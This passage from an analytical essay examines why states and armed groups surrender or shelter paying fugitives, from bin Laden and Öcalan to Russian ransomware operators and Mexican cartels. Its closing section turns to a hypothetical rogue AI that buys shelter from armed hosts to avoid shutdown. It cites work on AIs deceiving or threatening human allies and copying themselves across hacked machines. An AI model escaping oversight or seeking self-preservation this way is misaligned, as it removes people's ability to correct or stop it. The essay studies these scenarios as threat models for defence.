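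The argument is plausible, but it rests on what Chen probably knows, and none of these observers cites a Cambodian official or document to show that fear of exposure decided the matter. Cambodia had other reasons to choose China. It depended on China far more than on the United States, and Chen was born in China. The foreign ministry gave his birthplace as the official reason, saying that Cambodia had deported him to "his country of origin", according to AKP's *Cambodia Clarifies Legal Proceedings and Deportation of Chen Zhi* (2026). But it could give that reason only because Cambodia had just revoked his Cambodian nationality. In October, US prosecutors had still described him as a Cambodian national.

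It is also unclear whether Washington ever formally asked Cambodia for Chen or offered anything in return. If it did neither, Cambodia had a firm request from China, its main ally, and no competing formal request from the United States, which had charged Chen in Brooklyn.

Cambodia has tried to keep some goodwill with the United States. In February the minister in charge of its anti-scam commission, Chhay Sinarith, said it was working on the case with the United States and Britain as well as China, according to The Star's *UK, US cybercrime cooperation ‘continues’ after Cambodian Chen Zhi extradition to China* (2026). Cambodia can still give American investigators documents and help them trace property. It would choose which of its ministries' files to hand over, whereas a witness under cross-examination could reveal more than it wanted.

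## Clients who were kept: Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan and ransomware operators in Russia

Cambodia gave up Chen Zhi within months of the American charges, but not every host will surrender a client in response to threats or payment. The best-known exception is Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. The Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, refused to surrender him despite UN sanctions and then the threat of war, and lost power as a result. Russia has arrested some of the criminals behind ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, but it still shelters many of them.

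### Sudan's two fugitives

Bin Laden's previous host, Sudan, did send him away. Its Islamist government had also taken in Carlos the Jackal (Ilich Ramírez Sánchez), a Venezuelan terrorist whom France wanted for killing two of its security agents in 1975. In August 1994 Sudan let French agents take Carlos from Khartoum to Paris. Newspapers reported that France had given Sudan satellite photographs of rebel positions in return, but the French government denied any deal. By then Carlos was a largely inactive gunman with little to offer a host.

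Bin Laden was more useful to Sudan, where he built roads and invested in farms and companies. But in 1995 gunmen tried to kill Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, and the UN accused Sudan of sheltering suspects. The Security Council voted for sanctions in April 1996, and bin Laden left for Afghanistan the following month. Officially he left of his own accord, but Sudanese sources quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *New Secrets Revealed about Bin Laden’s Years in Sudan* say the country's Islamist leaders "sacrificed" him. The government also cancelled the registration of his main businesses, and a captured al-Qaeda member later said it had seized everything bin Laden owned in the country.

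No state wanted to take custody of bin Laden when Sudan considered expelling him. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults* (2004), Sudanese officials discussed the expulsion with Saudi Arabia in late 1995, but the Saudis had revoked his citizenship and did not want him back. The US ambassador encouraged Sudan to expel him but had no legal basis to ask for more. Sudan's defence minister later claimed that his government had offered bin Laden to the United States, but the commission found no credible evidence that it had.

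Under pressure, Sudan gave up bin Laden's business and expelled him, but it did not hand him over to his enemies. Expelling him was safer, because he remained free and had less reason to take revenge.

### Three years of talks

Bin Laden first settled near Jalalabad, where a local council not aligned with the Taliban supported his return. The Taliban became his hosts when they captured the city in September 1996. In *The Taliban File Part IV*, a collection of declassified cables, Elias (2004) counts 33 unsuccessful American approaches to the Taliban about bin Laden before September 2001. The cables mostly record what Taliban officials told diplomats, so they are better evidence of how the Taliban bargained than of what they privately wanted.

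Early on, the Taliban argued that there was nowhere to send bin Laden. In March 1997 Mullah Ehsanullah Ehsan, a member of their inner council, pointed out that Saudi Arabia had expelled him to Sudan and Sudan had expelled him to Afghanistan, and asked, "To where and how should he be expelled?" That December a Taliban delegation visiting Washington said that, if expelled, bin Laden would just go to Iran and cause more trouble, according to *The Taliban File* (Gandhi 2003).

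In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, and the United States fired cruise missiles at training camps in Afghanistan. Two days after the strikes, the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, telephoned the State Department, apparently the only time he spoke directly to a US official. He asked for proof of bin Laden's guilt and suggested that President Clinton resign. Meanwhile, two Taliban clerics issued a religious ruling that Muslims must protect bin Laden.

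The missile strikes may have made the Taliban less willing to give bin Laden up. Prince Turki al-Faisal, then head of Saudi intelligence, has said that Omar agreed to do so in June 1998, but angrily refused when Turki returned in September, after the strikes. There is no published Taliban record of the first meeting.

### The Taliban's partial offers

As talks continued, the Taliban proposed several arrangements that would have given the United States part of what it wanted. In October 1998, a Pakistani official told the US ambassador in Islamabad that the Taliban wanted to get rid of bin Laden, and recommended that the United States buy him for a large sum. Elias does not record the United States making an offer.

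The Taliban then asked for evidence to put before their Supreme Court, and set a deadline of 20 November. Common Dreams' *Taliban Regime Pressed bin Laden on anti-U.S. Terror* (2010) argues that they wanted a guilty verdict so they could hand him to Saudi Arabia. They may have, but they hardly acted as if they wanted a conviction. The United States supplied papers and a videocassette, but Omar's aide Wakil Ahmed Muttawakil said the Taliban had not shown the court the video because it contained "nothing new". The court found the evidence insufficient. Muttawakil then told the Americans that the ruling had not settled the matter, and blamed "Saudi pride" for blocking a separate Taliban proposal to Riyadh.

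In October 1999 the Taliban suggested that a panel of Islamic scholars try bin Laden, or that the UN or the Organization of Islamic Conferences monitor him inside Afghanistan, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Pressed Taliban to Expel Usama bin Laden Over 30 Times* (2004). In February 2001 they hinted that they might exchange him for US recognition of their government.

The Taliban's offers were less firm than Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, makes them sound. It reads the documents as showing that the Taliban repeatedly offered to hand bin Laden over if Washington gave them a way to save face. The Washington Post's *Taliban Met With U.S. Often* (2001) reports that the State Department always insisted on a trial in the American justice system, and none of the offers above promised one.

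It was also unclear whom the envoys spoke for. In September 1998 the Taliban's representative to the UN said that 80% of Taliban officials opposed sheltering bin Laden, and that Omar was the main reason he stayed. If so, some envoys may have made sincere offers that they had no power to carry out.

### Why Omar kept him

Money partly explains why the Taliban kept bin Laden. Ehsan denied in 1997 that bin Laden was giving them any, but US intelligence later estimated that al-Qaeda paid them $10 million to $20 million a year. The United States offered a $5 million reward for bin Laden in November 1998 and raised it to $25 million after the attacks of September 2001. Even $25 million equaled only 15 to 30 months of al-Qaeda's estimated payments, and the reward was meant for informers, not governments.

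Al-Qaeda also supplied fighters for the Taliban's war against the Northern Alliance, which still held part of the north. On 9 September 2001, al-Qaeda assassins killed the alliance's commander, Ahmad Shah Massoud. The United States could have offered the Taliban aid or recognition, but it was not going to fight the Northern Alliance for them.

Pakistan did much more for the Taliban than al-Qaeda did, though, and eased the pressure on them. From November 1999, UN sanctions banned most flights by the Taliban's airline and froze the Taliban's foreign assets. But by September 2000 US officials were describing Pakistani aid as "unprecedented", according to History News Network. The aid reportedly included fuel, funding and military advisers. Sudan had no comparable patron when it faced sanctions.

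Omar's religious position made it harder for him to hand bin Laden over. In 1996 he had taken the title Commander of the Faithful, which some caliphs had used to claim leadership of all Muslims, and surrendering a Muslim fighter to an American court would have undermined that claim. The Taliban's offers fit this explanation, because they would have left the verdict to Muslim judges or kept bin Laden in Afghanistan. Omar may also have come to share more of bin Laden's beliefs, in which case the protection was no longer purely bought. A US cable from December 1998 reported that he was moving towards pan-Islamism, perhaps under bin Laden's influence (History News Network's *Documents Show U.S. Officials Worried Mullah Omar Was Growing Closer*).

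Taliban officials preferred to cite hospitality, saying that Pashtun custom obliged them to shelter anyone who asked for refuge. They said Afghans would overthrow them if they gave bin Laden up, but also that most Afghans disliked him. Both claims could be true, since people may dislike a guest and still despise a host who hands him over, but the argument was also convenient. The Taliban still kept to it when bin Laden embarrassed them. In December 1998 they let him give interviews in which, they said, he was supposed to renounce terrorism. He threatened Americans instead, and a Taliban representative told US diplomats that the trick had not affected his status as a guest.

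The American offer was also vague. In September 2000 the US ambassador told a Taliban official that if they could get past bin Laden, "we would have a different kind of relationship". But he had earlier listed other disputes, above all the treatment of women, so the Taliban could reasonably expect more demands after a handover. Sudan's experience also offered little reason to cooperate. Sudan expelled bin Laden in 1996, but the United States imposed a trade embargo on it in 1997 and bombed a factory in Khartoum in 1998. No cable in these collections shows that the Taliban drew a lesson from this.

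Finally, Omar probably underestimated the danger. Within two months of the 1998 missile strikes, State Department officials worried that the strikes' effect was "a wasting asset". A senior US diplomat, Karl Inderfurth, delivered a warning in person in February 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Face to Face With the Taliban*. The United States then relied mainly on sanctions and more meetings, so Omar had some reason to think that he could survive whatever it did next.

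### The threat of war

After al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, President Bush demanded that the Taliban hand over bin Laden and every other terrorist in the country or "share in their fate". A council of Afghan clerics recommended asking bin Laden to leave voluntarily. Omar did not hand him over, and US bombing began on 7 October. The New York Times reported that Muttawakil had offered to seek a handover in return for a two- or three-day pause in the bombing, though the State Department told Dawn it knew nothing about this. The Taliban lost Kandahar, their last major city, in December, and bin Laden escaped.

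If we explain Omar's refusal by saying that the pressure came too late or that he did not believe the threats, we can't test the claim that enough pressure always works, because any refusal could be put down to weak pressure. By mid-October the United States was already bombing Afghanistan and had little left to threaten.

A better explanation is that Omar could not be sure a handover would save him. The penalty P in the protector's inequality is a reason to hand over a client only if the buyer will drop it afterwards. Bush demanded much more than bin Laden's handover, and the United States had "absolutely no inclination" to negotiate, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. had "Absolutely No Inclination" to Negotiate with Taliban September 2001* (2010). Omar might have given up bin Laden, lost the respect of his followers and faced an invasion anyway.

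### Ransomware groups and Russian intelligence

Ransomware operators are easier to shelter than bin Laden was. They rob mostly foreigners, take payment in cryptocurrency and never need to leave Russia. Many forbid attacks on Russia and other former Soviet states.

The most detailed account of the ransomware operators' protection is *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), by Recorded Future, a cybersecurity company that monitors criminal forums. Much of its evidence comes from leaked chats among members of Conti, a ransomware group, and Trickbot, the gang behind it. One member, "Professor", gave the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, a list to review, possibly of past victims. He also had contacts in the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, who wanted information about Covid-19. Recorded Future is not sure whether he worked for them as an informant or bribed them to avoid arrest. In July 2020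 the group broke into the network of Academi, an American military contractor, and Russian officials seem to have received some of Academi's files.

In a related set of leaked chats, a criminal linked Vitalii Kovalev, the leader of Trickbot, to the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency. Another researcher reported that a member of the Russian parliament had flown to Dubai on private planes with members of Conti. This evidence is suggestive but thin. Criminals have good reason to exaggerate their connections, and sharing flights does not prove that the politician protected them.

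Dobrynin, in *SAD i UK javno povezuju bivšeg FSB-ovca s ruskim hakerima*, reports that the United States and Britain have publicly linked Evil Corp, another ransomware group, to a former FSB officer, Eduard Benderskiy. He is the father-in-law of the group's leader, so kinship probably matters as well as money.

Officials also take ordinary bribes, and Moscow sometimes punishes them for it. Messieh (2024), in *Take the bribe but watch your back*, discusses a security officer whom Russia imprisoned for taking money from cybercriminals, and argues that the Kremlin wanted to maintain its "protection racket", not to stop cybercrime. A hacker who has bribed one officer may therefore still have no protection from that officer's superiors.

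### The REvil arrests

For a short time, American pressure on Russia seemed to work. In 2021 REvil, one of the world's most active ransomware gangs, used the software company Kaseya's servers to spread ransomware to thousands of companies. That year President Biden urged Vladimir Putin to act against such groups. In January 2022 the FSB raided addresses across Russia and detained 14 REvil suspects, saying it had acted at the request of the United States. US officials believed that one of them was also behind the attack that had shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier.

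Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. In April a Russian official said the United States had withdrawn from the talks on cybercrime and closed the channel for them. The timing suggests that Moscow made the arrests partly to gain goodwill, which was worth very little once the war began. The United States was also imposing severe sanctions over Ukraine, and would not have lifted them in exchange for a few hackers.

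Only eight of the 14 suspects reached court in the main case. In October 2024 a military court sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years for hacking and money laundering, according to The Record's *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison*. In June 2025 a court convicted the other four of payment card fraud and using malicious software, in a case that did not concern REvil's major ransomware attacks, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025). The court sentenced them to five years each but released them immediately because they had been in custody since early 2022. It also confiscated three luxury cars and more than $1 million in cash. Jones noted that month that the first four, including the gang's founder, were still in custody.

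Court reports show that the men sentenced in the REvil case spent more than three years in detention, although Recorded Future describes their sentences as suspended. This was real punishment, though lighter than they could have expected in the United States. In 2024 a Texas court sentenced a Ukrainian REvil affiliate, Yaroslav Vasinskyi, to more than 13 years. In August 2026 SecurityLab, a Russian news site, reported that the developer of another ransomware program, Ransom Cartel, had been sentenced to 16 years in the United States.

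### Giving up the money launderers

Russia still made some arrests after the cooperation ended. In September 2024, American and European authorities moved against Cryptex and two other money-laundering services run by Sergey Ivanov, which had allegedly handled more than a billion dollars in criminal proceeds. About a week later, Russian investigators announced they had detained nearly 100 people and seized $16 million. Recorded Future thinks the investigators must have been watching the business for some time to act so quickly. On this view, Russia had delayed acting on the case until Western pressure made it useful to do so.

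Kovalev fared much better. In May 2025 German police announced that he and three other Trickbot members were on the European Union's most wanted list, but as of October Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against any of them. The company attributes the difference to money launderers giving the state money but little intelligence, which makes them expendable.

This argument is partly circular, because the company infers a suspect's value in part from the fact that Russia has left him alone. The leaked chats provide some independent support. Rivalry between agencies could also explain the pattern. The Investigative Committee led the Cryptex case, and members of Conti thought the intelligence services were more sympathetic to them than the police were.

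Some arrests do not fit a simple division between important and unimportant clients, so even a well-connected hacker cannot be sure which group he belongs to. Russian police reportedly arrested the Trickbot member Fyodor Andreev in July 2024, two months after Germany named him. In November they arrested the ransomware operator known as "Wazawaka", whom the United States had charged the previous year. A few other Conti members were briefly detained or questioned.

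### Protection in 2025 and 2026

Russia has also traded prisoners it held to bring some of its criminals home from foreign prisons. In August 2024 it recovered the hackers Vladislav Klyushin, whose company had contracts with the Kremlin, and Roman Seleznev, whose father sat in parliament. In February 2025 Russia recovered Alexander Vinnik, who had pleaded guilty in the United States to laundering money, and then dropped its own case against him.

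The protection is much weaker abroad. Between June and September 2026 the United States extradited three Russian cybercrime suspects from Cyprus, Georgia and Thailand, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026). Having worked for the security services does not always help. Eckel, in *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand*, describes the arrest of Denis Obrezko, a former FSB employee who faces up to ten years in an American prison. Eckel adds that such arrests have become fairly rare, perhaps because most wanted hackers now stay at home.

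Western governments can also reduce the hackers' income, leaving them less to share with their protectors. Ransom payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024, according to figures cited by Recorded Future. On a criminal forum, one user argued that developers were safer in Russia even if they had to give a cut to the "structures", probably meaning the police and similar bodies. Another replied that the money would not last for ever, and that "your own will eat you to the bone" when it runs out.

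### What kept the protection in place

Money alone would probably not have saved these clients, because another state could have matched what they paid. They also provided services that the United States could not realistically offer, such as spying on the United States for Russia or killing Massoud for the Taliban. Such services can protect a client without being indispensable, as long as that particular protector would find them hard to replace.

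Hostility to the buyer also mattered, although it developed gradually. The Taliban wanted American recognition at first, and Russia made the REvil arrests when relations with Washington were already poor. After the invasion of Ukraine, Moscow could expect little reward for helping Washington and little extra punishment for refusing, because the United States had already imposed most of its penalties over the war.

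Russia also had the advantage of many clients. When the pressure rose, it could arrest a money launderer and leave Kovalev alone, much as the Wa army handed over workers before it moved against its own officials. The Taliban had no lesser fugitive whom Washington would accept in place of bin Laden. They could offer only to restrict or try him, but the United States wanted him in its own custody.

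None of this helps a client who starts to harm his protector. In April 2025 Russia arrested two heads of Aeza, a hosting company that had served cybercriminals and a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign, for allegedly hosting an online drug market that sold to Russians. *Passive Sponsors of Terrorism* (Byman 2005) describes a similar change in Saudi Arabia, which had long tolerated fundraising for al-Qaeda. The kingdom became somewhat less tolerant under American pressure after September 2001, but it cracked down much harder after attacks inside the country killed 34 people in May 2003.

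## What the cases share and what larger datasets show

Most of the protectors described so far gave up a client or part of his business, but seldom because a buyer offered more money than the client was paying.

| Client | What he supplied | Who wanted him | Pressure | Reward | Who gave him up or refused | Protector's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escobar | Drug business for his partners | Colombia, the United States, Cali | His own killings of partners | $3.9 million, immunity for informers | Former partners joined the hunt | Most prospered for a time |
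| Medellín traffickers in Panama | $4–5 million for one laboratory | The United States | Questions from US drug agents | US goodwill | Noriega gave up the laboratory, not its owners | Death threats; reportedly returned the money |
| Noriega | Intelligence, help for the Contras | US prosecutors, Panama's opposition | Scandal and indictments | A friendlier government in Panama | The US government | Lost an informer, then fought an invasion |
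| Kokang families | Control of a border district | China | A rebel offensive that China tolerated | Chinese diplomatic help | Myanmar's army | Kept China's support after losing the district |
| Chen Zhi | Over $18 million and investment | China, the United States | China's request, Western sanctions | Chinese goodwill | Cambodia, to China | Kept him out of a US court |
| Bin Laden in Sudan | Roads, farms, companies | No state would take him | UN sanctions | None recorded | Sudan expelled him | Reportedly took his property; US embargo followed |
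| Bin Laden in Afghanistan | Money and fighters | The United States | Sanctions, then war | Hints of better relations | The Taliban refused | Lost power |
| Ransomware operators in Russia | Stolen files, bribes | The United States, Europe | Requests, sanctions | US goodwill until 2022 | Russia arrested some and kept others | Kept its most useful hackers |

Eight cases can suggest why protectors give up their clients, but not how often they do. Political scientists have assembled much larger samples of terrorist groups and the states that shelter them.

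### Carter's study of sponsors and havens

In *A Blessing or a Curse?*, Carter (2012) asked whether help from a state keeps terrorist groups alive. He collected new data on these groups and distinguished the resources a sponsor provides from a safe haven in the sponsor's territory.

A group can fall apart from within, or the state it attacks can destroy it. Carter found that sponsors' resources helped groups hold together, but the target state was more likely to eliminate a group whose sponsor gave it a haven. He concluded that state sponsorship is a less serious problem for target states than many people had thought.

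A higher relative risk can still be a small absolute one. Suppose the target has a 1% chance each year of destroying an ordinary group, and a sponsor's haven doubles that to 2% (both figures are invented). Over ten years, the group with the haven would have about an 18% chance of being destroyed and the ordinary group about 10%, so most groups of either kind would survive the decade.

Carter's explanation is that the hosts inform on the groups they shelter. A government that shelters a group can expect the target state to bomb its territory or send troops across the border. The host also tends to know where the group's camps and leaders are. It can pass on some of this information so that the target deals with the group without a larger attack. In the protector's inequality, informing is a way to reduce P, the penalty for keeping the client.

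Another possible explanation is that weak groups are the ones that need sponsors. A group that can hold territory at home has less reason to depend on a foreign government, so its weakness might explain both why it needed the haven and why the target could destroy it. Carter's finding that sponsors' resources made groups less likely to fall apart from within counts against this, since weak groups should fall apart more often.

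That result is not decisive, because a sponsor's money could hold a weak group together without making it better at surviving an attack. The higher risk of elimination is also only indirect evidence that hosts supplied the information.

### Hosts that could act and hosts that could not

Carter's argument is about governments that chose to shelter a group, but some governments host a group because they cannot remove it. In *Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens*, Arsenault and Bacon (2014) classify havens by whether the host government wants to remove a particular group and whether it can. A group has no haven where the government is both willing and able, so there are three kinds of haven, in which the host is able but unwilling, willing but unable, or neither. They apply the test to each group separately because a government may fight one group and shelter another. Pakistan,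 their main example, contains several kinds of haven at once.

Only a host able to remove a group can give up the whole group in a deal, although a weak host may still know where some members live and pass that on. Arsenault and Bacon write that the governments of South Yemen, Sudan and Afghanistan, which sponsored the large havens of 1970 to 2001, supported the groups there and could have removed them. Snyder and Durán Martínez made a similar point about Mexico, where the officials worth bribing were the ones who could enforce the law. A group hiding in mountains that no government controls lives less comfortably, but nobody there can hand over the whole organisation.

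Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a host state is unwilling or unable to act against a group it shelters, and the host may prefer it that way. Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues model this problem in *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*. A terrorist group forces its target to give way with probability p. A host that sponsors the group raises this to bp, and a host that opposes the group lowers it to p/b, where b measures the state's capacity and runs from 1 for the weakest states to 2 for the strongest. If p is 0.3 and b is 1.5, the group succeeds with probability 0.45 when the state supports it and 0.2 when the state works against it.

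The target would like to punish sponsors and help hosts that oppose the group, but it cannot tell them apart. A sponsor therefore gains by posing as a host that is doing its best. The target has to judge states by their capacity, and it tends to spare very weak states, which probably could not sponsor anyone, and strong ones, which are too valuable as trading partners. Sanctions fall mostly on states in the middle, such as Syria and Pakistan.

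Pakistan also shows that a well-informed host can do the opposite of what Carter describes and use what it knows to help its client against the buyer, in this case the United States. Pakistan joined the American campaign against al-Qaeda after September 2001, took American aid and lost thousands of soldiers fighting the Taliban. But Bapat and colleagues write, partly on the basis of leaked documents, that during the campaign it appears to have frequently warned al-Qaeda operatives of coming US drone strikes.

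### Syria and Abdullah Öcalan

A host may give way because it fears an attack on its own soil, as Syria did when it expelled Abdullah Öcalan in 1998. Öcalan led the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which had been fighting the Turkish state since 1984, and Damascus had been his base for nineteen years, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Kurdish Question in Turkish Politics* (2001). Syria had long-standing disputes with Turkey, so he was useful to it for reasons other than money.

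Al Majalla's *The story behind Abdullah Öcalan’s high-profile exit from Syria* reports that Syrian officials sometimes asked Öcalan to leave when tensions rose. But they rejected Turkey's demands to extradite or expel him, and had repeatedly broken promises to drop the PKK.

On 16 September 1998 General Atilla Ateş, the commander of Turkey's land forces, gave a speech near the Syrian border calling on Damascus to expel Öcalan (Al-Monitor, 2013). Turkey massed troops on the border. By 1 October, according to Syrian documents published by Al Majalla, President Hafez al-Assad was meeting his vice-president, Abdulhalim Khaddam, in Latakia to discuss the crisis.

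Assad was badly placed to fight. According to an analysis by the Washington Institute, most of his troops were in Lebanon and on the Golan Heights, and he never reinforced the lightly policed border with Turkey. Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, travelled between Damascus and Ankara and probably helped to convince him that the Turkish threat was serious. Syria expelled Öcalan in October. On 20 October, in what The Independent called "a surprise capitulation", Syrian officials meeting in the Turkish city of Adana agreed to close the PKK's camps and refuse Öcalan entry.

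Turkey had made threats before. Three days before the agreement, Makovsky and Eisenstadt (1998) wrote in *Turkish-Syrian Relations* that Turkey was showing "unprecedented resolve this time", though they doubted that Syria would keep its word. Assad also had a simpler choice than Mullah Omar did three years later. At Adana the Turks would discuss only Syrian support for terrorism, so Assad could reasonably expect the threat to end if he gave way. Omar faced a much longer list of demands.

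Syria did not hand Öcalan over to Turkey, just as Sudan did not hand over bin Laden. Italy detained Öcalan in November 1998, and Turkey did not capture him until February 1999. The episode supports the part of Carter's argument about a host's fear of attack, but it is not an example of secret informing, and Turkey did not eliminate the PKK, which survived the loss of both its haven and its leader.

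The wider pattern is that sanctions alone do little. Bapat and colleagues counted 25 cases between 1945 and 2005 in which governments threatened sanctions against hosts of foreign terrorists. The governments imposed sanctions in 15 of these cases and got a good outcome in only four. In all four, someone had also used or threatened military force.

The sanctions record probably understates what economic threats can do, because a host that fears sanctions enough will give in before anyone imposes them. Most of the 15 hosts in the sample had already decided that they would rather endure sanctions than give in. Sudan, which let bin Laden go a month after the UN voted for sanctions, may have been closer to the hosts that such a sample misses.

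### Mexico after the officials changed

Criminals who pay for protection are a closer match to bought protection than terrorist groups are, and the best statistics on them come from Mexico. Snyder and Durán Martínez had no separate count of drug killings when they tested their account of how protection broke down there. Trejo and Ley (2017) built one for *Why Did Drug Cartels Go to War in Mexico?* to explain why the cartels began fighting each other in the 1990s, when the federal government had no major campaign against them.

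Trejo and Ley's database contains 4,257 killings from 1995 to 2006, taken from three national newspapers. When a report did not name the groups involved, they looked for assault weapons, signs of torture, or a message left with the body, according to Sanchez and Sarantides (2025), who reuse the data in *Land titling and political alternation*. Trejo and Ley compared states where an opposition party had won the governorship with states that the PRI still held. Opposition governors were associated with 55% to 79% more violence across four statistical models, as Corcoran (2017) reports in *Study sheds new light on roots of Mexico cartel wars*.

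Trejo and Ley also interviewed former opposition governors about what happened after the elections. The new governors had replaced senior and middle-ranking officials in the state attorney's office and the judicial police. These officials had been protecting the cartels, so the governors unintentionally ended this protection by replacing them. The cartels responded by raising private militias, often from former policemen and soldiers. They first used the militias to defend their territory against rivals and the new authorities, and later to take territory from others.

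In *Fighting Turf Wars*, a chapter of their 2020 book, Trejo and Ley follow the process through six states, from Baja California in 1989 to Guerrero in 2005. Each change of party set off a further arms race. By 2006 the death toll had passed 1,000, a threshold scholars use to classify a conflict as a civil war.

The officials who collected the cartels' fee had lost their jobs, though the fee was the same and nobody was offering a reward for giving up the cartels. Ley told Democracy Paradox in *Guillermo Trejo and Sandra Ley on the Political Logic of Criminal Wars* (2021) that the new police could be corrupted too, and that the cartels did form new networks. But a trafficker who paid an official in the 1990s could no longer assume that the official would still be in office after the next election. This lowered d, the weight on future dealings, and gave the cartels a reason to spend money on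 gunmen as well as bribes.

The evidence that changes of governor caused the violence is fairly strong, though not conclusive. In another chapter, *Why Cartels Went to War*, Trejo and Ley use synthetic controls, a method that compares a state with a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before the change. But the killings database begins six years after Baja California elected its first opposition governor, so it has no data from before the change there. Newspapers may also have reported killings more freely in states the PRI had lost.

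The Guadalajara cartel, which had brought the main traffickers together, also broke up in the same years. It split into several rival groups after police arrested its leader in 1989. The breakup affected much of the country, so it cannot easily explain why states with opposition governors had more killings than the rest.

Sanchez and Sarantides examine a further cause, a programme that turned communal farmland into individually owned plots. Private ownership made land easier to buy or extort, and the programme weakened the village bosses who had managed the land for the PRI. In the study's 1,876 mostly rural municipalities, land titling raised the yearly chance of a drug killing by about two percentage points where the mayor was from an opposition party, nearly as much as the sample average of 2.3%. The association was strongest where the PRI had also lost the governorship. A change of mayor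 alone had a fairly small effect, perhaps because higher officials controlled larger areas and so provided more valuable protection.

### What the records leave out

Betrayals are better documented than loyalty. Much of what is known about Noriega's dealings came out at his trial, and Chinese courts supplied many of the details about Kokang. A trafficker who pays a general for thirty years and dies a free man is never indicted, and probably no one writes a book about him. A collection of well-documented cases will therefore make protection look less reliable than it is.

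Some samples are biased in the other direction. Arsenault and Bacon argue that havens prolong terrorist groups' lives, and point out that at least 39 of the 58 groups then on the US list of foreign terrorist organisations had one. But a list of surviving groups leaves out any that were destroyed because their hosts informed on them. Arsenault and Bacon also define a haven as a place where a group has little to fear from counterterrorism, which excludes a country whose government is secretly passing on the group's addresses, even if the group feels safe there.

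The case histories also leave out hosts who gave up their clients secretly. If Carter is right, some hosts inform quietly and let the target state take the credit. A host may have given up a fugitive who appears to have been caught by good police work, and neither the host nor the police would have much reason to admit it.

It is also uncertain how far findings about terrorist groups apply to criminals who pay for shelter. In Carter's data, the state usually pays the group it sponsors and gets a weapon against an enemy in return. Such a group is harder to replace than a trafficker, and the host may share its cause, so the host would probably protect it for longer. But states are far more willing to threaten war over terrorists than over drug dealers or fraudsters. These differences have opposite effects on whether a host gives up its client, so Carter's finding is a poor guide to how likely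 a paying fugitive is to be surrendered. The Mexican data do cover criminals who pay for protection, but they measure killings rather than surrenders.

### Which conditions recur

In nearly every case where a protector gave up a client, the protector's circumstances had recently changed. Requests had little effect while the protector could refuse them without consequence. Turkey demanded Öcalan for years, Chinese police investigated Chen Zhi's group for more than five years, and US diplomats raised bin Laden with the Taliban about 30 times. Syria gave way on Öcalan once Turkish troops were on its border. The Kokang families lost their protection after they lost the district they were supposed to hold, and Noriega lost his after the officials who valued him most left the government.

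It also mattered whether the state seeking the handover could ease its pressure on the protector. Turkey could send its troops home, and China could go on supporting the governments of Myanmar and Cambodia. The United States could offer Russia little relief once the war in Ukraine had begun.

Protectors often tried to give up as little as possible. Noriega surrendered a laboratory and its workers, the Wa army handed over low-level scammers before it moved against its own officials, and Russia arrested money launderers. Sudan and Syria expelled their guests without handing them to anyone. How much further a protector had to go depended largely on whether the state that wanted the client would accept a substitute.

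Cash was much less important. None of these governments is known to have handed over a client for money, and according to the official account, the $3.9 million reward for Escobar did not lead to his address. States mostly gained goodwill, aid or the end of a threat. Protectors did not have to lose a war before giving up a client, since neither Syria nor the Wa army had lost a battle. A client's power to take revenge sometimes affected how a protector betrayed him. It may have got the Medellín traffickers their money back, but it did not save their laboratory.

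Pre-emptive betrayal is the hardest to judge. The only possible example here is the army's supposed race with the rebels to deliver the Kokang families. These cases are a poor test of the idea because it applies to a client who depends on several people at once. Assad, Omar and Noriega each had enough power to decide for themselves and little reason to fear that a subordinate would sell the client first.

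## Why a discovered rogue AI would be worth handing over

Suppose a rogue AI pays an armed group for a building, guards, computers and electricity, and local officials take a share of the fee to ignore the power bill. A foreign government then traces a payment or a shipment of chips to the building, works out what is running there and demands the AI. The group's commander could cut the power and let in the government's technicians. He could also deliver the machines along with the model weights, the file of numbers that lets whoever holds it run a copy of the AI. Or he could refuse and keep collecting the fee.

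### Human helpers in earlier writing

The scenario is hypothetical, but several writers have considered parts of it. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, asks how AIs no cleverer than people could survive when people can switch off their servers. He suggests the AIs might recruit human allies by deceiving them, threatening them or promising them better treatment once AIs were in charge. The AIs would give these allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money. The allies would rent servers and buy property for an "AI headquarters", which the authorities might not notice because on paper it would belong to humans. AIs could also make a deal with a government to help defend their territory.

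Karnofsky presents allies as a way for AIs to avoid being shut down. But an ally who rents the servers also knows where they are and could sell that information.

An AI might not need a host. If it ran entirely on hacked machines, there would be no host to hand it over. In November 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, cites it for the idea that an AI could copy itself across the world's computers and coordinate the copies over the internet.

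The forum post *Non technical strategies for confronting a human level AI* suggests why an AI might flee. An AI that wanted its goals to survive could design a successor, but it might not know how to make the successor share those goals. If it judged designing one too risky, it might try to protect its own existence instead.

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published several studies of how governments might respond to a rogue AI, including *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* by Somani, Friedman and colleagues. Vermeer's paper, another of these studies, covers only technical measures, although he thinks non-technical ones, such as coercing or persuading the AI, would probably be critical to an overall strategy. Paying off the AI's human hosts would also be a non-technical measure.

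The claim that the hosts would sell the AI is therefore an inference from these accounts and the record of human fugitives. It assumes that powerful states would want the AI badly and that other ways of stopping it would be costly. If so, those states should be willing to pay more or make stronger threats to get it than they do for a person.

### How badly states would want it

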